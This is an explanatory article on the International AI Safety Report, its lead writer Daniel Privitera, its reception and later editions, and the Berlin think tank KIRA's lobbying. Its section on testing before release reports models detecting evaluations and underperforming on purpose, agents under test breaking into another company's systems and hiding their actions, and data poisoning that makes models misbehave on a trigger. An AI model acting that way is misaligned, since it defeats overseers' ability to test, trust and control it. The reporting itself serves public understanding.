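# Daniel Privitera and the International AI Safety Report

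## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what did its lead writer do?

Daniel Privitera is the founder and executive director of the KIRA Center, an independent AI policy think tank in Berlin. He was lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of existing research on what the most capable AI systems can do, the risks they pose and technical methods for managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. Bengio and his team published an Interim Report, titled "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", in May 2024 and the full version on 29 January 2025. A second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, with different lead writers.

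### From Bletchley Park to Paris

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the nations present agreed to support a report of this kind. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, and its AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, that the report was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

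On 1 February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the project's principles and procedures. The plan was to publish in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. Bengio's team delivered the Interim Report on schedule, at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. The second publication came out a few weeks late. The writers stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024 and published in late January 2025, and the report went to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.

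Soon after the cut-off, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report asking readers to keep this in mind when reading its risk assessments.

### Which AI the report covers

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) assesses only general-purpose AI. It calls an AI model general-purpose if the model can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so, and an AI system general-purpose if it runs on such a model. The model is the mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and the system is the usable product around it, such as the ChatGPT app. Adapting a model can mean training it further on a much smaller dataset, prompting it in particular ways or building it into something larger. A general-purpose model still counts if a developer has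 adapted it mainly for a narrower job.

The various tasks can all belong to one field, so the report's definition covers AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as well as chatbots such as GPT-4o. The term is also much weaker than "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Several systems already met the report's definition in 2024.

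The report does not cover narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. It therefore leaves out many known harms, such as biased decisions by specialised hiring software, although the writers drew on evidence about narrow systems where relevant. They said they focused on general-purpose AI because it had advanced fastest and researchers had studied its risks less. In the Interim Report they also cited limited time.

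### How the text came together

Under the procedures, Bengio, as Chair, had the final say on nearly every decision, including the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the content, down to the wording.

Bengio began with the scope, taking advice from the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the panel's members for the Interim Report, and the OECD joined them for the full one. Some members were academics or researchers, like Germany's Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Others were officials, like Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Bengio also appointed the writers and a group of senior advisers, while the secretariat handled recruitment and advised him on whom to choose.

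The writing group then drafted the text. Because the field moves quickly, writers could cite work that had not been peer reviewed if it was of high quality. Signs of quality included an original contribution, a clear account of methods and their limits, a fair discussion of objections, and influence among scientists. These leave much to judgement, and the writers changed the term for them from "criteria" in the Interim Report to "indicators" in the full report.

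Senior advisers gave direction and support during the drafting. The panel had to meet at least twice for each report to comment on drafts, with Bengio chairing. The secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the edits. Panel members then received a near-final version. Bengio settled any remaining disagreements, and a member who still objected could have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in the Interim Report.

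So governments could advise and object, but the procedures gave them no veto. The UK's role is a little less clear. It owns the copyright, its institute supplied eight of the ten secretariat staff named in the January 2025 report, and the secretariat's duties include advising the Chair on how to make the text suit a policy audience. Bengio wrote in his forewords to both versions that the UK had agreed to complete independence for the scientists. The formal rules support him on who decides, but they don't establish how much the secretariat's suggestions influenced the text in practice.

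### What changed between the two versions

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the Interim Report, drew on 75 experts, and the January 2025 report drew on 96. The 2025 contributor list adds up to that number: Bengio, a Scientific Lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. The 75 excludes Bengio, so the two totals are not exactly comparable. The abstract of the preprint edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the number of contributors as 100, and the MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report* page gives it as "over 100". Neither includes a breakdown, so 96 is the safer figure.

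For the Interim Report, Bengio deliberately took no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest, and very little from civil society. The Interim Report still cited company research, marking those references with an asterisk, and Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony. In his closing note, Bengio acknowledged that excluding companies was a drawback, because they had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on assessing and reducing risk. He invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next version.

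Fourteen companies and 19 civil society organisations later reviewed the full report. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not among them, though it reviewed the 2026 report. Bengio credited the reviewers with making the text more comprehensive. The report doesn't include their comments, so readers can't tell what any one company asked for or got.

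The full report also adds a section on models that anyone can download, which the Interim Report did not discuss in detail. The full report gives more attention to gaps in the evidence and to the difficulties policymakers face.

### What the lead writer did

The procedures of February 2024 provide for a Chair, a writing group, senior advisers, a panel and a secretariat. The titles "lead writer" and "scientific lead" appear only in the contributor lists. The Interim Report lists Privitera first in the writing group, with "(lead writer)" after his name. The January 2025 report lists him under his own heading, directly below that of the Scientific Lead, Sören Mindermann.

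According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Sören Mindermann*, Mindermann had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and worked on the report with Bengio and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The January 2025 report lists the Scientific Lead as the contact for questions about its content. This suggests a rough division of labour in which Bengio made the decisions, Mindermann was responsible for the science and Privitera ran the writing, but no job description has been published for Mindermann's or Privitera's role.

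The closest description of the lead writer's job comes from the next edition of the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people under the Chair, the lead writers and the chapter leads, all of whom consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it where appropriate. Privitera probably did much the same a year earlier. He may have had more to do, since the 2026 team had two lead writers and three chapter leads, while the January 2025 list has one lead writer and no chapter leads.

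Specialists evidently did much of the drafting. Tobin South led the two sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre the one on copyright, according to the MIT Media Lab, where both worked. One member of the group, Elizabeth Seger, is labelled a "generalist writer", which suggests that most of the others had particular subjects. No public source ties Privitera to a section, and under the procedures the contributors share credit for the whole report. Saying that he "wrote" it would therefore be an overstatement, and there is no basis for crediting him with any single finding.

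How Privitera got the job is also undocumented. Formally, Bengio appointed the writers. He and Privitera had written an essay together in 2023, but nothing on the public record links it to the appointment.

### Whose views, and what about policy?

A disclaimer at the front states that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported it. This is compatible with the next lines, which give the Chair ultimate responsibility, if responsibility means answering for a fair summary of the evidence. The contributors say they disagree on questions "minor and major", so a sentence in the report may describe a range of expert opinion that no single contributor holds. A reader can't quote it as Privitera's own opinion, or as Germany's. From the Second Key Update of November 2025 onward, the disclaimer says only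 that the text does not "necessarily" represent those views.

The procedures also require neutrality and rule out policy recommendations. In the January 2025 report, the writers say they aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For instance, they explain what a technique for testing models can and can't detect, and let governments decide whether to require it.

The line is hard to hold perfectly. In the conclusion of the Interim Report, the writers invoked the precautionary principle, which they took to imply "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. They named no law or agency, but they did tell governments what to do next. The choice of subject also has an effect, since both versions leave the benefits of AI largely out of scope, and the writers warn that sound policy has to weigh those benefits against the risks.

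### Privitera's credits in later editions

After the Paris summit, the UK agreed to keep running the secretariat until the participating countries chose a permanent host, and Bengio stayed on as Chair for 2025. His team also began issuing Key Updates, shorter publications between the full editions. Privitera remained involved in a smaller role.

| Publication | Privitera's credit | Lead writers |
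|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Lead writer, listed within the writing group | Daniel Privitera |
| January 2025 report | Lead writer, under a separate heading | Daniel Privitera |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | "Interim Lead 2026", within the writing group | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "Interim Lead 2026", within the writing group | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |
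| 2026 report, February 2026 | Special Adviser to the Chair for the planning phase (February–July 2025), then consultant | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |

Privitera and Mindermann both hold the title "Interim Lead 2026", which is unrelated to the Interim Report of 2024. Neither the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) nor the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains the title. It most likely means that the two led preparations for the 2026 edition until Clare and Prunkl took over. The dates in the 2026 report fit this reading, since the planning phase ended in July 2025. By October, the title may therefore have referred to work that was already finished.

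Clare and Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, and Clare discussed it in that role on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026)). Privitera's KIRA colleague Philip Fox, who had joined the writing group for the January 2025 report, was one of the 2026 edition's four core writers. Privitera was the only lead writer of the first report and its interim version and has not held the title since, although AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, a speaker profile, states that he "is a lead writer" of the report without specifying an edition.

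## How was the report received, and how have its findings fared?

The first objection to the report came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio printed two of his comments on a page headed "Differing views" at the end of the Interim Report. No other panel member's disagreement appears there.

### Ireland's dissent

Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". The writers stated that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought their language could make the outlook seem bleak to readers whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

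In his second comment, he asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and for this assessment to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. In these, an organisation works out how a system could affect people's rights before building or deploying it.

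The January 2025 report addressed human rights, but only briefly. In the chapter on risk management, Bengio and his co-authors called human rights impact assessments "highly relevant for AI systems of all kinds", and in a table of methods they noted that the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. The contents list has no section on education, and the report still concentrated on technical remedies.

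The change in tone is easier to see. The January 2025 report states in its opening pages that AI is helpful most of the time, in most applications. It also warns, in a key finding headed "AI does not happen to us", that uncertainty can make people fatalistic. This is close to what Seoighe had asked for, but his comment may not have been the cause, because the Interim Report already contained a shorter, similar passage.

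Seoighe seems to have been satisfied. He stayed on the panel, and the January 2025 report has no page of differing views. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he explained that the team had dealt with the rights objection in later versions, and that Ireland had mainly wanted a reference to the effect on individuals. He also pointed to Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, as a new member of the core writing group. (The contributor list has her as a senior adviser.)

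He did not repeat his complaint from the year before about tone, and said the report's purpose was to examine what can go wrong. That is a fair description, and it largely answers his earlier complaint, since a survey of risks is bound to read as negative. The danger he had identified remains for anyone who takes the report as an overall verdict on AI.

### Press and expert reactions

Coverage of the Interim Report focused on the lack of consensus, as Computer Weekly's headline suggests: "Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety". The article quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who welcomed the report and called for democratic governance of AI based on independent research. It doesn't mention that she was one of the report's senior advisers.

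In January 2025, Silicon Republic covered the report's risks, from scams to energy use. The Guardian published an article on what the report "says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more", in the words of its headline. A week later, a Sky News headline referred to the "godfather" of AI, meaning Bengio, and the dangers of "superhuman" systems. Depending on the outlet, readers could see the report presented as a broad survey or as one famous scientist's warning.

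Antonio Krüger, the German panel member, called the report a good and comprehensive stocktaking in a press release issued on publication day by DFKI, the research centre he heads (*AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He thought the greatest danger came from faulty systems. AI that does not work as people intend, he said, could gradually influence society once it is part of everyday life. He suggested making systems that learn from data more reliable by combining them with formalised knowledge about the world. He also wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone, a policy recommendation that the report's own rules would have excluded.

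Seoighe's remark about tone remains the clearest charge of alarmism against the report. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who led the section on open models, made a related complaint about the wider debate. He told Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, that arguments about AI safety had shifted from evidence towards speculation and existential risk. He proposed looking instead at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing technology makes possible. As an example, he cited a 2023 MIT class which showed that a language model could help malicious people create a bioweapon, but he said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

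Kapoor still thought the report worthwhile because it drew on people with "wildly different opinions" and set out where they disagreed. He had helped to write it, so this is not an outside endorsement, but it does show that a sceptic of the more dramatic scenarios could put his name to the result.

The most developed criticism came from Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who argued a week after publication that the report framed safety too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a discipline that grew up around hazards in complex engineered systems. On this view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisation running it, so examining a model alone cannot establish it. A model can be reliable, consistently doing what it was built to do, and still be part of an unsafe system.

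The report classes bias and unreliability as "unintended harm", but Dobbe argued that developers who can foresee a malfunction should not get to call the harm unintended. He noted that the writers never explain how they chose their list of risks or whether it is complete. He also argued that safeguards added to a finished model may come too late. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, which goes much further than anything in the report.

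As Dobbe acknowledged, the report already contains part of the answer. It recommends a system safety approach, criticises the industry's habit of building first and testing afterwards, and states that managing risk "cannot be left in the hands of the scientific community alone". Dobbe replied that this advice is missing from the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read. His criticism of the emphasis seems right. The stronger claim, that no general-purpose system can be safe, depends on how much risk counts as safe, and the report leaves that choice to governments.

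### What governments did with it

The British and French ministers responsible for AI, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, wrote a joint foreword to the January 2025 report. They described the report as laying the foundation for discussions at the Paris summit, and they promised to keep up the momentum. The foreword shows what use the organisers had in mind, but it isn't evidence of whether any delegation changed its position after reading the report.

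In the summit's best-known speech, US Vice President J.D. Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Ali reads the speech as a sign that US policy was moving from safety to opportunity. Kapoor thought Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down, but warned that companies would take more risks if governments openly disowned safety.

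A year later the United States withheld its support from the 2026 report. Bengio confirmed that US officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Their reasons are unknown. The officials may have disliked the content, but the US had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements and bodies. The Department of Commerce, whose official had sat on the panel for the first report, did not respond to a request for comment.

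*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations that nominated a panel member, down from 30 a year earlier. China, the UK and the EU remained among the backers. The loss of US support was mostly symbolic, since the scientists could finish the work without US approval, but the US government has the most direct authority over many of the leading AI companies.

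Support of this kind is also a fairly weak endorsement. A government that nominates a panel member has agreed to take part but, according to the disclaimer, has not adopted the findings. Citation is a weak sign of approval too, since Dobbe cited the report to criticise it.

The report's influence on policy is harder to establish. The official announcement of the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said that the findings would inform the AI Impact Summit in India, much as the ministers had promised for Paris. Bengio sounded less certain in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, where he said that AI was advancing faster than methods for managing its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act.

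The report's ideas appear most clearly at the United Nations, where a new scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel identified an "evidence challenge" in which policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is nearly the same as what the January 2025 report called the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on risks with little evidence and waiting until it may be too late. However, Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so he may have brought the idea with him. The panel's report is also only advice, which governments would still have to turn into laws or spending.

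### What the later editions covered

Bengio's team checked its own work as it went along. The First Key Update, in October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the overall effect on jobs and wages was still small. It also described a change in how companies handled biological risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a weapon.

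The Second Key Update, a month later, covered safeguards. It reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year before. But skilled attackers who had ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could also be enough to make a model misbehave when given a particular prompt.

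The 2026 report covered evidence published before December 2025. It focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence dilemma is sharpest. Four findings from the first report, published in January 2025, show how well it has held up.

### Training compute

The International AI Safety Report projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. It estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which gives 64 times over three years and 128 times over three and a half, so the projection simply extended the trend.

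Whether the report was right about the computing power used for training remains unresolved, because leading developers seldom publish the figures and outsiders have to estimate them. The First Key Update offers some support, since the four largest training runs up to that point were all for models published in 2025.

The same update made the projection less important. Bengio and the writers found that many of the past year's biggest gains had come after the initial training stage. Developers rewarded models for solving problems correctly and let them use more computing power while working on an answer. The January 2025 report had described the second method as a promising new direction. Anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs alone would probably have underestimated it. By the 2026 report, Bengio saw no slowdown over the previous year, and the writers judged current trends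 consistent with further improvement through 2030.

### AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report described them as capable of many simple tasks but unreliable on complex ones, especially those with many steps. The First Key Update revised this upwards, with reservations. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task that the best systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a person would need. Results in more realistic settings were much worse. In a simulated software firm, the best agents finished 30% of 175 office tasks. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

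Real paid work was even harder for agents. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The report's January 2025 finding therefore still held that October.

Thirteen months later, that claim needs serious qualification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores on the same index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, so "unreliable" is still defensible. But a client now has a reasonable chance of getting professional work back from an agent, which was almost never true in 2025. The 2026 report came out too early to cover most of this change. Its writers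 expected that, if the pace held until 2030, AI would complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days.

### Cyberattacks

The January 2025 report judged AI systems capable of low- and medium-complexity hacking tasks. It described rapid progress but said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

By October, the writers had better evidence about AI's use in both cyberattacks and defence. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. AI companies were also reporting that criminals and state-linked groups used their models. Bengio and the writers still thought AI was poor at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance.

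The following year's edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence. In the interview with Transformer, Bengio gave the example of an attack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to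 a weaker model.

The original warning about where AI was heading has held up well, but the description of what AI could do went out of date within about a year. It is still unclear whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage. Anthropic staggered its release to try to give defenders a head start, which makes sense only if either side could gain the advantage.

### Tests before release

The report's finding about testing has gained the most support. In January 2025, Bengio and the writers warned that a model could pass every current test and still be unsafe, partly because tests differ from real use. Some companies had given outside evaluators only a few days with a new model. The writers also cited an argument, then mostly theoretical, that if an advanced agent can tell a test from the real world, testing may never be able to show that the agent is safe.

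The First Key Update reported tentative evidence of this. A small number of laboratory studies had found models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour, for instance by performing worse than they could. The 2026 report described the problem as a growing obstacle to measuring risk. Bengio added that researchers had read the models' intermediate reasoning and concluded that the difference in behaviour was not a coincidence.

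*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model treats a test like ordinary use, though the figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it misled anyone. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI reports in *AI safety* that OpenAI has found its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

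In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the companies that had reviewed the January 2025 report. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in a brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

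This bears on another judgement from January 2025, when the International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that existing AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The report used that term for AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a wider definition, which includes any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop the agents at OpenAI, so the incident does not meet the report's definition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

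## What has the report meant for KIRA's standing?

When Bengio's team began work on the report in early 2024, KIRA was less than a year old. Privitera had set it up in Berlin as a non-profit company with €1,500 of share capital. Its first accounts, the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), begin on 15 March 2023. By the end of that year, it had received €74,500 in donations and spent about €15,000 on staff, including €8,000 for its managing director.

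The accounts carry the words "Aufklärung über KI Gefahren" (raising awareness of AI dangers) beside the company's name. KIRA gives a broader purpose in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It says it helps policymakers and the public understand modern AI, brings together science, politics, business and civil society, and wants a constructive debate about both opportunities and risks. It does this through research, public outreach and workshops.

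KIRA reported the following figures to the Lobbyregister in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Registrants report figures as ranges, and KIRA named only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total.

| | 2023 (from March) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total donations | €70,000–80,000 | €140,000–150,000 | €170,000–180,000 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,000–40,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
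| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,000–20,000 | €50,000–60,000 | €30,000–40,000 |
| Other named donors | None | Joel Richard, €40,000–50,000 | Mercator Stiftung, €10,000–20,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,000–30,000 | €40,000–50,000 | €110,000–120,000 |
| Full-time posts in lobbying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

KIRA received no public grant above €10,000 in any of these years. Staff costs of €15,000 seem too low for the two lobbying posts for 2023, so either people worked largely unpaid or KIRA counted the number of people rather than the hours they worked.

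Donations to KIRA roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, partly because the first year was short, and grew by about a fifth in 2025, the year the full report came out. Most of the new money in 2025 came from the GTR Foundation, which had supported KIRA from the start and now provided about two-thirds of the total. If the report helped KIRA attract donations, they came mainly from a donor that already knew the organisation.

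The register lists three lobbyists for KIRA: Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht. Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until the end of 2022. He is a visiting scholar at a Washington think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Anton Leicht*.

### Privitera's views and contacts before the report

Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Bengio and Privitera published an essay in TIME arguing that societies do not have to choose between AI progress, safety and democratic participation. They proposed a "Beneficial AI Roadmap" for pursuing all three.

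Privitera was also taking part in the debate over the AI Act, the EU's law regulating AI. Negotiations had broken off over whether the Act should cover general-purpose models. In Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), an interview published on 24 November, he said that strict rules should be limited to the strongest models. The interviewer introduced him as a doctoral candidate at Oxford and the head of KIRA.

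KIRA likewise lobbied for binding transparency and testing duties on the companies that provide general-purpose AI, not only on those that use it. Negotiators agreed on a text with such duties in December 2023, and KIRA then urged the German government to approve it. Many others were pressing for similar rules, and KIRA does not claim credit for the outcome in its entry in the register.

On 6 December, Bengio submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk, in which he thanked 13 people for feedback, including Privitera and Sören Mindermann (Bengio, 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). So Bengio had worked with his future lead writer and Scientific Lead before work on the report began.

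The statement was openly advocacy. Bengio recommended that developers of potentially catastrophic AI be required to show that it was safe before fully training or releasing it, and that regulators have an off-switch. Giving feedback on a text doesn't imply agreement with it, so these proposals can't be attributed to Privitera.

### The EU Code of Practice

Privitera's next public role was in the EU. The AI Act sets out general duties for providers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These are models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could do large-scale harm across the EU market. The law thus has the kind of structure Privitera had argued for in 2023, with the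 strictest duties for the strongest models.

The final *Code of Practice* (2025) dates from 10 July 2025. A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits itself to a cycle of work on each model:

- It writes a framework for managing systemic risks and names the people responsible for them.
- It identifies and analyses the risks, including by testing the model. Four risks are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.
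- It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. It also has to protect the model itself from theft.
- It reports its reasoning and results to the EU's AI Office, and later any serious incidents.

Independent experts wrote the Code in four working groups, each with one or two chairs and several vice-chairs. Bengio chaired the third, on technical measures against systemic risk, and Privitera was one of his vice-chairs. The chairs and vice-chairs took written comments on the first draft until 28 November 2024. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), they concentrated on refining the commitments and left making the parts fit together for later. They then discussed the draft with participants, and Bengio's group met on 13 January 2025. After the final version came out, chairs and vice-chairs also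 wrote answers to common questions about it.

The AI Office coordinated the process, and member states monitored it through their own board. Because the drafts list everyone's names, outsiders can't tell which passages Privitera wrote.

The January 2025 report can't be why Privitera got the position, because he was already signing drafts of the Code by November 2024. The Interim Report had come out half a year before that and may have helped, but so may the fact that he was already working for the chair of the group.

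### The case for a German AI security institute

KIRA's main campaign in Germany has been for a state institute to study the most capable AI models. Privitera and Leicht complained in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (October 2024) that other countries were quickly setting up such bodies and hiring technical talent, while Germany showed far too little determination.

The detailed proposal followed on 17 March 2025 in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025). The institute would spot new trends in AI and their political implications, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats that AI makes possible. It would not regulate anyone. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and two other ministries on the day it appeared.

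Fox and Leicht argued mainly that without its own experts, Germany would have to rely on the US or the UK to pass on what their institutes found, and those governments might not, particularly where their own interests were at stake. Even if they did, Germany would need someone in Berlin able to judge the information. Fox and Leicht did not think the EU's AI Office could fill the gap, because it has no mandate for national security. It is also a regulator, and they expected companies to be more open with an adviser that had no power to punish them.

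For the same reason, they wanted a clear division of labour between the institute and the Federal Network Agency, which was due to enforce the AI Act in Germany. They proposed making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, so that it could act quickly and compete for staff. They cited the UK's planned spending of about €60 million a year as a guide to cost. KIRA adds in the lobby register that the institute should be exempt from the rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying more than the civil service, and should eventually have access to classified material.

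Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute on 8 June 2026. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that it would assess AI risks, examine laws for use in a crisis and promote exchange with other countries. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that it opened in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a virtual body staffed by two existing agencies. According to Invest in Berlin, the Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, including loss of control.

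KIRA got an institute without regulatory powers, but not the separation it wanted. One of the two founding agencies is the Federal Network Agency, the regulator that Fox and Leicht meant to keep apart from the institute. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) also warn that developers may hold back confidential information if they fear that the agency could use it against them. They also favour a federally owned company, but in July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the permanent legal form. The planned second phase also goes beyond KIRA's narrow mandate, as the institute is to look at the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to share findings with business and civil society.

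It is unclear how much KIRA contributed to the decision. Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Fox and Leicht themselves cited an open letter from German academics calling for one. Bitkom, the digital industry association, pressed for a similar design. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) connects the wider public attention to a debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the German financial system. Anthropic had announced that model only two months before the decision, whereas KIRA's article was 15 months old, so Mythos is the more likely trigger. KIRA may still have helped to shape the plans available to officials, but Pralle and colleagues do not mention KIRA in the main text of their account.

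### What the report added

KIRA had its first donors before the report, and Privitera already had links to Bengio and views on general-purpose AI, so the report probably did not create KIRA's standing from nothing. His existing ties and expertise better explain his roles in both the report and the Code, although no public source gives the reason for either appointment.

The report gave KIRA a credential that few think tanks of its size can offer, and KIRA uses it. Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University, helped write both full editions, and Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox* introduces him as a co-author of the report. A more recent conference profile, Bitkom's *Dr Philip Fox*, lists the report among his publications and says that he advises European governments, without naming them. Privitera gave a keynote at Bitkom's summit in September 2025, listed in the programme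 as *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (2025).

The most impressive sign of KIRA's standing is an October 2025 study of German data centres co-written by Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government on the economy. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) estimated that Germany had less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity and would fall further behind. They calculated that using AI throughout business and government by the end of 2028 would take the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, or 6 million if Germany also trained leading models at home. KIRA sent the study to six federal ministries and offices and to members of parliament.

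The author notes introduce both Fox and Privitera by their work on the report. There is no evidence of why Schnitzer, a prominent economist, took part, though this credential may have helped. KIRA does not always lead with the credential. The copy of the March 2025 article in the lobby register, from seven weeks after the report came out, describes Fox only as a member of the think tank.

### A neutral report and a lobbying organisation

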